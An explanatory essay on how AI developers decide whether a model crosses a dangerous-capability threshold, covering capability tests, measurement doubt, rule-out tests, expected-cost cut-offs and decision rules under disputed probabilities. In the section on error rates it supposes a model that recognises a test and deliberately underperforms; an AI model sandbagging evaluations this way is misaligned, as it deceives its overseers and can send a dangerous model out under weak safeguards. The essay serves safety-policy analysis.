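# How to Classify an AI Model When It Is Unclear Whether It Crosses a Dangerous Capability Threshold

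## Capability thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, or can help a person do it. Developers of the most advanced models run these evaluations for a few dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials, which take the most work, measure how much the model helps by comparing the results of a group that attempts a task with it and a group that attempts the task without it.

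A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks danger only loosely. Thresholds based on the probability and size of harm would track danger best, but nobody can yet estimate those reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and most developers use them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

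The frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share one threshold, with small differences in wording. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes it as the point at which a model gives people with little scientific training significant help towards a biological weapon, beyond what they could get from other resources. A model crosses Anthropic's version, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. CB-1 covers only known weapons, and new ones fall under a separate, higher threshold called CB-2.

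Crossing a threshold triggers two kinds of protection. Security measures guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. For models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers in real time, controls who can get an exemption, and pays outsiders to report ways around its defences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison commit developers to holding back a release when they cannot put adequate safeguards in place.

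### From a test score to a set of safeguards

Nobody can test the CB-1 threshold directly, since that would mean having novices build a weapon. Developers instead give the model some other test and judge from its score how much the model would help a real novice. They then use that judgement to place the model at a level, above or below the threshold, and the level sets the safeguards. The developer's formal decision about the level is called the determination.

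Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) describes three kinds of automated test relevant to CB-1, each with a mark that the company would consider notable. On two long virology tasks about designing a complete process for acquiring a pathogen, the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, experts had averaged 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. The last test concerned DNA fragments that would get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening. Even its "low concern" mark required success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one.

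Anthropic treats a mark such as 0.80 on one test as a sign worth noticing, but the threshold itself is defined by a sentence about novices and weapons, so the scores still needed interpreting. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities may cross CB-1, conceded that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model does, and applied the CB-1 safeguards.

### Where doubt enters

Some of the doubt is ordinary measurement error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, calls for developers to state how many questions a test contains, because a short test measures ability imprecisely. On a test of 48 independent right-or-wrong questions, a model whose true success rate is 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so any score from 46% to 74% would be unremarkable. Mythos 5.1 cleared the mark on one of its long virology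 tasks by a hundredth of a point. Scores also depend on the software around a test. On Anthropic's older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic reasonably does not regard these differences as meaningful for CB-1, but differences of that size can determine whether a model clears a mark.

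Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. For example, a model may score badly only because it refuses dangerous requests, so testers prefer variants without safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity group a variant with no biological safeguards. Anthropic used a similar variant of Mythos 5.1 for several tests, but even that variant occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks.

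Resources also matter. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the human participants in one CB-2 test had two to ten times the resources of the model they were compared with, but still agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that outsiders keep finding better elicitation techniques after a release, so a model may show an ability months later that nobody could elicit at launch. Readers of system cards can seldom check for these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion.

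A high test score may also not mean that a model can help someone carry out the real task. SecureBio found that one unreleased OpenAI model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. But a novice would also need a laboratory, materials and considerable manual skill, and the test does not measure whether the model could make up for their absence. The think tank CSIS argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that evaluations should measure how much closer a capability moves a particular actor to a specified harm. Anthropic has similar doubts about its own DNA-screening test, whose automatic marking can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not, and plans to retire it. Using human judges does not solve the problem. When chemistry experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to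 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0.

Some doubt about whether a model crosses a threshold comes from the threshold's wording, and more testing cannot settle it. Company frameworks speak of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about how much help that is. Companies also measure this help against different baselines. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. The same model could therefore count as a significant help under OpenAI's baseline but a slight one under Amazon's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that cybersecurity thresholds often don't specify whether the person using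 the model is a novice or an expert. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio says that thresholds for biology are less well defined than those for cyberattacks.

### Rule-out tests

Many of the tests in use are easier than the task they stand in for. Such a test can serve as a rule-out test, meaning one that most dangerous models would pass, so failing it is evidence of safety but passing it proves little. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than assisting with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, so it makes sense to test further.

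Failing a test can change the estimated probability that a model is dangerous more than passing it does. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless models would pass a certain test, and the evaluators initially think the model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 11%, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40). If it passes, the probability rises only to about 61%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60).

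Rule-out tests were useful to developers while models failed them, because a failure showed that the model was safe. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, another LessWrong essay, argues that as models pass the easy tests, companies write somewhat harder ones, and at each stage experts can still disagree about whether a model that passes is dangerous. Once a model has passed every rule-out test, developers can no longer use those tests to show that it is safe, but they haven't shown that it is dangerous either. Several leading models reached that point in 2025, when, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, multiple companies released models with heightened safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

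### Misses and false alarms

A classification can be wrong in two ways. It is a miss if it places a model below a threshold the model has crossed, and a false alarm if it places a model above a threshold the model has not crossed.

| | Developer classifies the model as below | Developer classifies the model as above |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has crossed the threshold** | Miss: a dangerous ability goes out under ordinary safeguards | Correct: stronger safeguards cover a dangerous ability |
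| **Model has not crossed the threshold** | Correct: ordinary safeguards are enough | False alarm: stronger safeguards restrict a model that did not need them |

The two errors harm different people. The public bears the harm from a miss, and some people would exploit one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked bad actors' attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). A false alarm costs the developer money and makes the model less useful to legitimate users, as when a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question. Developers may never find out whether they have made an error, or which one, because a miss can stay hidden until someone exploits it and nothing in particular happens after a false alarm. With the same evidence, a developer can make misses rarer only by accepting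 more false alarms, but better evidence can reduce both.

### Four responses to doubt

Rounding up means treating a model as above a threshold when the evidence leaves doubt. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 and CB-1. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025 that the company would treat the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards. Rounding down means treating a model as below the threshold when there is the same doubt. A developer can do this without announcing it, by reporting no clear sign of a crossing and releasing the model under ordinary safeguards.

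A developer can also gather more evidence. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for closer assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. But the most informative tests are slow, and release schedules are short. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, also on LessWrong, points out that uplift trials are expensive and may not reflect the most likely attackers or the equipment they could get.

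The remaining option is to leave the model unclassified and choose safeguards on other grounds. Anthropic comes close to this when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place. It says it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A developer still has to choose safeguards for a model in use, even while it runs more tests or declines to classify the model. Those safeguards will be closer to what one side of the threshold requires than to what the other does. For example, a developer that releases a model under ordinary safeguards while an uplift trial continues is treating the model as below the threshold until the trial ends.

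All four responses leave the threshold where it was. Developers sometimes move it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Unlike rounding, which settles how to treat one model whose position is uncertain, moving a threshold changes the standard for every model. If a developer rewrote CB-1 so that "significantly help" became "make success likely", a borderline model might drop clearly below the threshold even though nobody had learned anything new about it. The developer would need to justify that change with an argument about how much help is dangerous, which can't be drawn from one model's test scores.

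## How the costs of each error set the point at which to round up

A developer with a borderline model cannot rule out error, but it can choose the decision with the lower expected cost. This is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s about whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Richardson applies a similar model to weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*, for people who must decide whether to pay for protection against bad weather that may not come.

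### The cut-off probability

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, given all the evidence so far. The stronger safeguards impose a burden F on the developer and its legitimate users, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the model has crossed the threshold and is released under ordinary safeguards, the expected harm is M. The stronger safeguards would avert a share e of that harm, leaving (1 − e)M.

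| | Cost of rounding down | Cost of rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has crossed the threshold (probability p)** | M | F + (1 − e)M |
| **Model has not crossed the threshold (probability 1 − p)** | 0 | F |

The expected cost of rounding down is pM. The expected cost of rounding up is F + p(1 − e)M, because the developer pays F in either case and the remaining harm arises only if the model is dangerous. Rounding up is cheaper when

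F + p(1 − e)M < pM.

Subtracting p(1 − e)M from both sides leaves F < peM, and dividing by eM gives

p > F / (eM).

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability. Above it, rounding up has the lower expected cost, and below it rounding down does.

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert 80% of the 25 units of harm from a dangerous model, so F = 1, e = 0.8, M = 25 and eM = 20. The cut-off is then 1/20, or 5%. If the model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, rounding down costs an average of 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 units, and rounding up costs an average of 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75. If the chance is only 2%, the averages are 0.50 for rounding down and 1.10 for rounding up.

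The cut-off depends only on the harm that the safeguards would avert, because harm they can't prevent occurs under either decision. A threshold with M = 1,000 and safeguards that avert 2% of the harm has the same 5% cut-off as one with M = 25 and safeguards that avert 80%. Severe potential harm therefore doesn't justify rounding up unless the safeguards would avert enough of it.

### The textbook form

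Many textbooks instead write the rule as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this version for automatic classifiers and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The cut-off is 50% when the two errors cost the same, and it falls as the cost of a miss rises relative to that of a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

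The two forms agree if each error's cost is measured as regret, the difference between what the decision cost and what the best decision for that model would have cost. A false alarm has a regret of F, because rounding down would have cost nothing. A miss costs M, and rounding up would have cost F + (1 − e)M, so the regret is eM − F. The two regrets add up to eM, so the textbook fraction becomes F / (eM). In the example, the regrets are 1 and 19, and 1 / (1 + 19) is again 5%.

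Medicine has the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. When B is 19 times H, the threshold is 5%. The paper also derives a version in which the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the product of the treatment's efficacy and the harm of the disease, which has the same form as F / (eM).

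It is easy to forget to subtract F from the cost of a miss. In the example this hardly matters, because the threshold comes out at 1/21, or 4.8%, instead of 5%. But if the response to a crossing cost 50 and still averted only 20, the same mistake would give a threshold of 50/70, or 71%. A developer that was 80% sure of a crossing would then incur a cost of 50 to avert an expected 16. Elkan's remedy is to measure every cost from one fixed baseline, which in the table above is a harmless model under ordinary safeguards.

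### What belongs in M

M is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, not the damage done by a catastrophe, since most such releases might lead to no catastrophe at all. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show one way to calculate such a figure. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. They then subtract the harm that attackers would have done without the model.

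OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly as hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and releasing a model that has crossed the threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. The expected harm, M, is then $200 million. If the stronger safeguards cost $8 million and avert 80% of that harm, they avert $160 million, so the cut-off is 8/160, or 5%.

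A developer that mistakenly put the full $200 billion into the formula would get a cut-off of 0.005% and round up almost every model it made. It could also make the opposite mistake by comparing the model's chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of its chance of having crossed the threshold, with the 5% cut-off. In this example, a model with a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold has a 0.015% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that compared 0.015% with 5% would not round the model up, because it would have counted the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe twice, once in that figure and once in M. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of the same double counting in medicine, for instance where a new blood clot both defines the disease and measures its harm.

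Company frameworks don't supply these numbers because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, they mostly use capability as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. People therefore dispute both the probabilities and the costs, but the form of the rule stays the same.

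The cut-off also depends on whose losses are counted. The formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost by the public and a dollar lost by the developer. Suppose a developer bore all of F but expected to bear only a tenth of the averted harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If it counted only its own losses, eM would be 2 instead of 20, and its cut-off would rise from 5% to 50%. At a probability of 15%, it would then round down, while the public would want it to round up.

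### From a test result to a decision

The probability p should combine the latest test result with what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose that before testing, the developer gives a model a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold. The developer then runs the rule-out test described above, which 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe models would pass.

Of 1,000 models in this position, about 100 would have crossed the threshold, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 that had not crossed it, 540 would also pass. So about 15% of the models that pass (95 of 635) would have crossed the threshold, compared with about 1.4% of those that fail (5 of 365). With a 5% cut-off, the developer should round up after a pass and round down after a fail.

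The developer would have rounded up without any test, because 10% is already above the cut-off. A pass slightly strengthens the case for rounding up, and only a fail would change the decision.

Now suppose the test is saturated, meaning models have improved so much that nearly all of them pass, including 99.5% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.1%. The developer still rounds up, but because of what it believed before the test. If it had started at 3%, a pass would have left the probability at about 3%, and it should have rounded down. Since either decision could be right for a model that "passed a dangerous capability test", readers also need to know how many safe models would have passed.

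Anterola and colleagues leave the hacking benchmark Cybench out of their proposed measures because the best models already score about 93%. On a persuasion test, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company noted that this test also appears saturated.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strong a test result must be before it justifies releasing a model. The calculation starts from the prior odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety before the test. It also uses the loss ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A reassuring result is strong enough if

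(chance of the result from a dangerous model) / (chance of the result from a safe model) ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

In the running example, the loss ratio is 19 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the right-hand side is about 0.47. A dangerous model fails the original test 5% of the time and a safe one fails it 40% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 0.125, well below 0.47, so a model that fails the test does not need to be rounded up.

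Kaur also shows that the standard is harder to meet for rare behaviour. Suppose a developer starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It wants to show that a model gives harmful answers at half of some worrying rate, rather than the full rate, by running prompts and finding no harmful answers. It needs about 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100.

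Choosing the point at which to round up requires knowing how often dangerous models pass and how often safe models do. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. The rate for safe models is even harder to estimate.

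Errors in these rates can reverse a decision. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms will fail more often than the positive control did. Suppose this lowers the share of dangerous models that pass the original test from 95% to 70%. Of the 1,000 models, 30 dangerous ones and 360 safe ones would fail. A model that failed would then have a 7.7% probability of being dangerous, so the developer should round up despite the fail.

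### Why the same doubt can call for opposite decisions

If a model has passed the original test and has a 15% chance of having crossed a threshold, whether to round up depends on how bad each error would be at that threshold.

| Response to a crossing | F | eM | Cut-off | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that work well | 1 | 20 | 5% | Round up |
| Safeguards that avert less harm | 1 | 5 | 20% | Round down |
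| Halting development | 50 | 20 | None | Round down |
| Halting development, with more harm at stake | 50 | 500 | 10% | Round up |

In the second row, the safeguards cost as much as before but prevent only a quarter as much harm, perhaps because users have found ways around them or attackers can get equally good help from a rival's model. The model is as likely to be dangerous as in the first row, but rounding up now costs 1 and prevents an expected harm of 0.75.

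Costs can also change after a launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Blocking fewer requests lowers F for legitimate users, which lowers the cut-off. If the looser safeguards also let more dangerous requests through, eM falls too, which raises the cut-off. For example, if F fell from 1 to 0.5 and eM from 20 to 15, the cut-off would drop from 5% to 3.3%. If eM fell to 5 instead, the cut-off would rise to 10%.

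The third row describes a threshold at which the developer stops all work on a model. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that eight of twelve company policies set conditions for halting development. Here F / (eM) is 50/20, or 250%, which no probability can exceed, so halting would cost more than it averts even if the developer were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. In Elkan's terms, the costs fail a basic condition of reasonableness, and the lowest-cost policy is to classify every model as below it.

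A company that has promised to halt at some threshold presumably rejects those numbers, because the promise makes sense only if halting prevents more harm than it causes, so that eM is greater than F. The further eM exceeds F, the less certain the company needs to be before it halts. If eM is 62.5, the cut-off is 80%, and the company should halt only when it is fairly sure the model has crossed the threshold. If eM is 500, as in the last row, the cut-off is 10%, and a 15% chance of a crossing is enough to justify halting.

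When a developer already has safeguards for a lower threshold, the decision to round up to the next one should depend only on the additional costs and benefits of the next set of safeguards. Suppose a model above the higher threshold would do 100 units of harm, and the existing safeguards would avert 60 of them. The next set would cost another 10 units and avert 30 of the remaining 40. The cut-off for rounding up is then a 33% probability (10/30) that the model is above the higher threshold. A developer that credited the new safeguards with all 90 units averted by both sets would get a cut-off of 11% and round up too readily.

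Doctors also require more certainty before treating some diseases than others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Malaria can kill quickly, and chemotherapy is very toxic. An AI developer that is equally unsure about two thresholds can likewise round up at one and down at the other without being inconsistent, as long as the reason is a difference in the costs of the errors.

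### Estimating how capable a model is

A developer may want to report a level of capability instead of a yes or no. Suppose it regards a 70% success rate on realistic laboratory problems as the dangerous level, and its best estimate of a model's success rate is 60%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. If underestimates and overestimates were equally harmful, it should report 60%.

Now suppose each point of underestimation costs 19 and each point of overestimation costs 1. Economists call this asymmetric linear loss, because the cost of each kind of error grows in proportion to its size, but at different rates. Raising the reported figure by one point saves 19 if the true value is higher and costs 1 if it is lower. The developer should keep raising the figure until the expected saving equals the expected cost, which happens when the chance that the true value is higher is 1 in 20.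 The best figure to report is therefore the 95th percentile of the developer's estimate, or about 71.5% if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. In general, the right percentile is the cost of underestimation divided by the sum of the two costs. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same result for users of weather forecasts and traces it to Koenker and Bassett (1978).

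Rounding up when the 95th percentile is above the dangerous level is equivalent to using the 5% cut-off, which means rounding up when the chance that the true value is above that level exceeds 5%. In the example, the chance that the true value is above 70% is about 7.7%, so the developer should round up under both methods.

Better measurement reduces the adjustment. With four times as many independent problems, the standard error would fall to 3.5 points. If the best estimate stayed at 60%, the 95th percentile would be about 65.8% and the developer could round down. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) makes the general point that the best amount of bias changes over time and depends on the shape of the uncertainty. A fixed adjustment of 11.5 points would be too large after a precise test and too small after an imprecise one.

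Linear loss may be too simple if large underestimates are disproportionately dangerous. Missing a small amount of ability might help a few more experts, while missing a large amount might put a weapon within reach of many novices. The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for this kind of problem in 1975, in a study of property valuation. It is called LINEX, because the cost grows almost linearly for errors in one direction and almost exponentially for errors in the other. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes it as

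L(Δ) = b[exp(aΔ) − aΔ − 1],

where Δ is the reported value minus the true value, b is a positive number that sets the scale, and a sets the asymmetry. A negative a makes underestimates the expensive error. With a = −0.2 and b = 1, underestimating by 10 points costs about 4.4 and underestimating by 20 costs about 50. Overestimating by the same amounts costs about 1.1 and 3.0.

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the best figure to report under LINEX loss is the central estimate minus a/2 times the variance (the square of the standard error). Here that is 60 + 0.1 × 49, or 64.9%. With the smaller standard error of 3.5 points, it would be 61.2%. Halving the standard error cuts the LINEX adjustment to a quarter, but only halves the adjustment under linear loss. The LINEX figure doesn't correspond to a fixed cut-off probability, so it is better suited to reporting a level of capability than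 to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Zellner set out to show that a biased forecast can be rational. But readers can't tell from past errors alone whether a forecaster biased the forecast on purpose or by mistake. A developer that reports 71.5% should therefore also report the 60% that the evidence supports, so that readers can see how much was added for caution.

### When another test is worth running

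Another test is worth running only if it improves the decision enough to justify the resources it uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal would reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

In the earlier example, the model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, F = 1 and eM = 20, so without more evidence the developer rounds up. A perfect test would confirm that decision 15% of the time and otherwise show that the model was safe, saving the developer the cost of the safeguards. The test is therefore worth 0.85F, less the cost of delay. If waiting for the result would cost more than 0.85F, the developer should apply the safeguards and release the model without the test.

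Below the cut-off, a test is valuable because it can catch misses. At a probability of 1.4%, the developer would round down, and a perfect test would avoid the 19F regret of a miss about 1.4% of the time, so the test is worth about 0.26F. Perfect information is worth most at the cut-off, 0.95F in this example, because the two decisions have the same expected cost there.

Real tests are worth less than a perfect one. Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe models would pass a harder test. If the probability that the model is dangerous starts at 15%, a fail would lower it to about 2.2% and let the developer round down, while a pass would raise it to about 44%. The model would fail 69.5% of the time. Allowing for the dangerous models that fail, the test is worth about 0.40F, less than half the value of a perfect test. Starting from 10%, the saturated test discussed earlier would change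 the decision less than 2% of the time and is worth less than 0.01F.

If the harder test costs 0.1F in money and delay, it is worth running when the probability of a crossing is between about 1.7% and 26%. Outside that range, the developer should skip the test, rounding down below it and up above it. Doctors call these limits the test threshold and the treatment threshold, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* credits to Pauker and colleagues in 1980. A more expensive test is worth running over a narrower range. At a cost of 0.4F, the range is about 3.5% to 14.8%, so a developer who estimates 15% should skip the test and round up.

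A test has no value if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies this principle to medical tests. In the third row of the table, halting development would cost 50 and avert 20, so even a perfect test would not help the developer decide whether to halt. The developer also has to be able to act on what it learns. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluations produced findings every two weeks but which updated its live system only three times in five months. The slow updates suggest that the firm was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although it may instead have had a policy of bundling changes together. If a developer's stronger safeguards would take months to build, starting to build them may do more good than running another test.

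## What to do when the probabilities and costs are disputed

The cut-off formula uses the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the burden of the safeguards, and the harm they would avert. Experts who have read the same test results may disagree about all three. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and recommends using estimates to inform high-stakes decisions, but not to determine them. It also warns that developers may have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

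Decision theorists have devised several rules that need less information. The examples again assume that safeguards cost 1 unit (F = 1) and avert 20 of the 25 units of harm from a dangerous model (eM = 20).

### Rules that do without the probability

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed one such method in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). The tester sets the highest acceptable rate for one type of error, then makes the other type as rare as possible. For a capability threshold, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, a developer would set a maximum miss rate and then minimise false alarms.

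Suppose dangerous models' test scores form a bell curve around 70 and safe models' scores form one around 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. A developer that accepts a 5% miss rate should classify any model that scores above 53.6 as dangerous, because only 5% of dangerous models score lower. It will then also classify about 36% of safe models as dangerous. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers the cutoff to 46.7 and raises the false alarm rate to about 63%.

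This method ignores how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. A model that scores 55 is above the first mark, so the developer rounds it up. But if the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous beforehand, that score lowers the chance to 3.9%, and rounding down has the lower expected cost. A score of 50 leads to the opposite mistake if the developer started from even odds. The model is below the mark, so the developer rounds it down, but it still has a 12% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 5% cut-off.

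Maximin, which also requires no error rates, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as the philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The worst outcome of rounding down costs 25. The worst outcome of rounding up costs 6, with 1 for the safeguards and 5 for the harm they fail to prevent. The developer therefore rounds up, even if the chance of a crossing is one in a million. The same is true whenever eM exceeds F.

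The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), called this kind of rule extreme conservatism, because following it means acting as if the worst possible probabilities were the true ones. Jeffrey accepted that people should sometimes act with maximum caution, but gave no account of when. Steel discusses an answer from Stephen Gardiner, who would use maximin only if nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution sacrifices little and is certain to prevent catastrophe, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. Borderline models seldom meet these conditions, since tests provide some evidence about the probability, and the safeguards in the example let a fifth of the harm through. Steel also points out that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the precaution is also the right choice under many other rules.

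Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret. Here the maximum regret is 1 for rounding up and 19 for rounding down, so the rule leads to rounding up. It does so whenever F is less than half of eM, which makes it less cautious than maximin when safeguards are expensive.

| F | eM | Probability of a crossing | Lowest expected cost | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
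| 1 | 20 | 15% | Round up | Round up | Round up |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% | Round down | Round up | Round up |
| 12 | 20 | 15% | Round down | Round up | Round down |
| 50 | 20 | 15% | Round down | Round down | Round down |

Both rules are useful when people dispute the size of the harm. With F = 1, anyone who puts eM above 2 will round up under either rule, whether they think it is 3 or 3,000. But each rule in effect assumes a probability. Maximin gives the same answer as the expected-cost rule would if the model had certainly crossed the threshold, and minimax regret gives the same answer as it would at even odds. A developer that has good reason to put the chance at 0.1% would be ignoring that information by using either rule.

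### When experts give a range

Experts who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to represent such beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities.

Suppose experts put the chance that the model crosses the threshold between 1% and 15%. At 1%, rounding down has the lower expected cost, at 0.25 against 1.05 for rounding up. At 15%, rounding up has the lower expected cost. The experts' range includes the 5% cut-off, so comparing expected costs doesn't settle which way to round.

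Disagreement about the probability matters only when some estimates are above the cut-off and others are below it. If the estimates ran from 6% to 60%, every expert would round up, and if they ran from 0.1% to 4%, every expert would round down. The same check works for disputed costs. If F is between 0.5 and 2, and eM is between 10 and 40, the cut-off is between 1.25% and 20%, so a developer should round up a model with a 25% chance of having crossed the threshold, whichever figures are right.

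*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares rules for cases where the range of probabilities does not identify one best option. One rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range. With a range of 1% to 15%, it permits both rounding up and rounding down. This accurately reflects the dispute, but it lets a developer facing a release deadline choose whichever option it prefers.

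Another rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), compares the options by their highest expected cost over the range of probabilities. For both options, that is at the top of the range, where the expected cost is 3.75 for rounding down and 1.75 for rounding up, so the developer rounds up. In general, the developer following this rule rounds up whenever the highest estimate in the range exceeds the cut-off.

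The drawback of this rule is that the most worried expert decides the classification. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 15%, the average is 2.4%. At that probability, rounding down costs 0.60 and rounding up costs 1.12, so averaging favors rounding down. Averaging seems better if the tenth expert is merely more pessimistic by temperament, but using the worst probability is safer if that expert has seen the model do something the other nine have not seen. If the developer allows every probability from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes ordinary maximin, as Troffaes notes.

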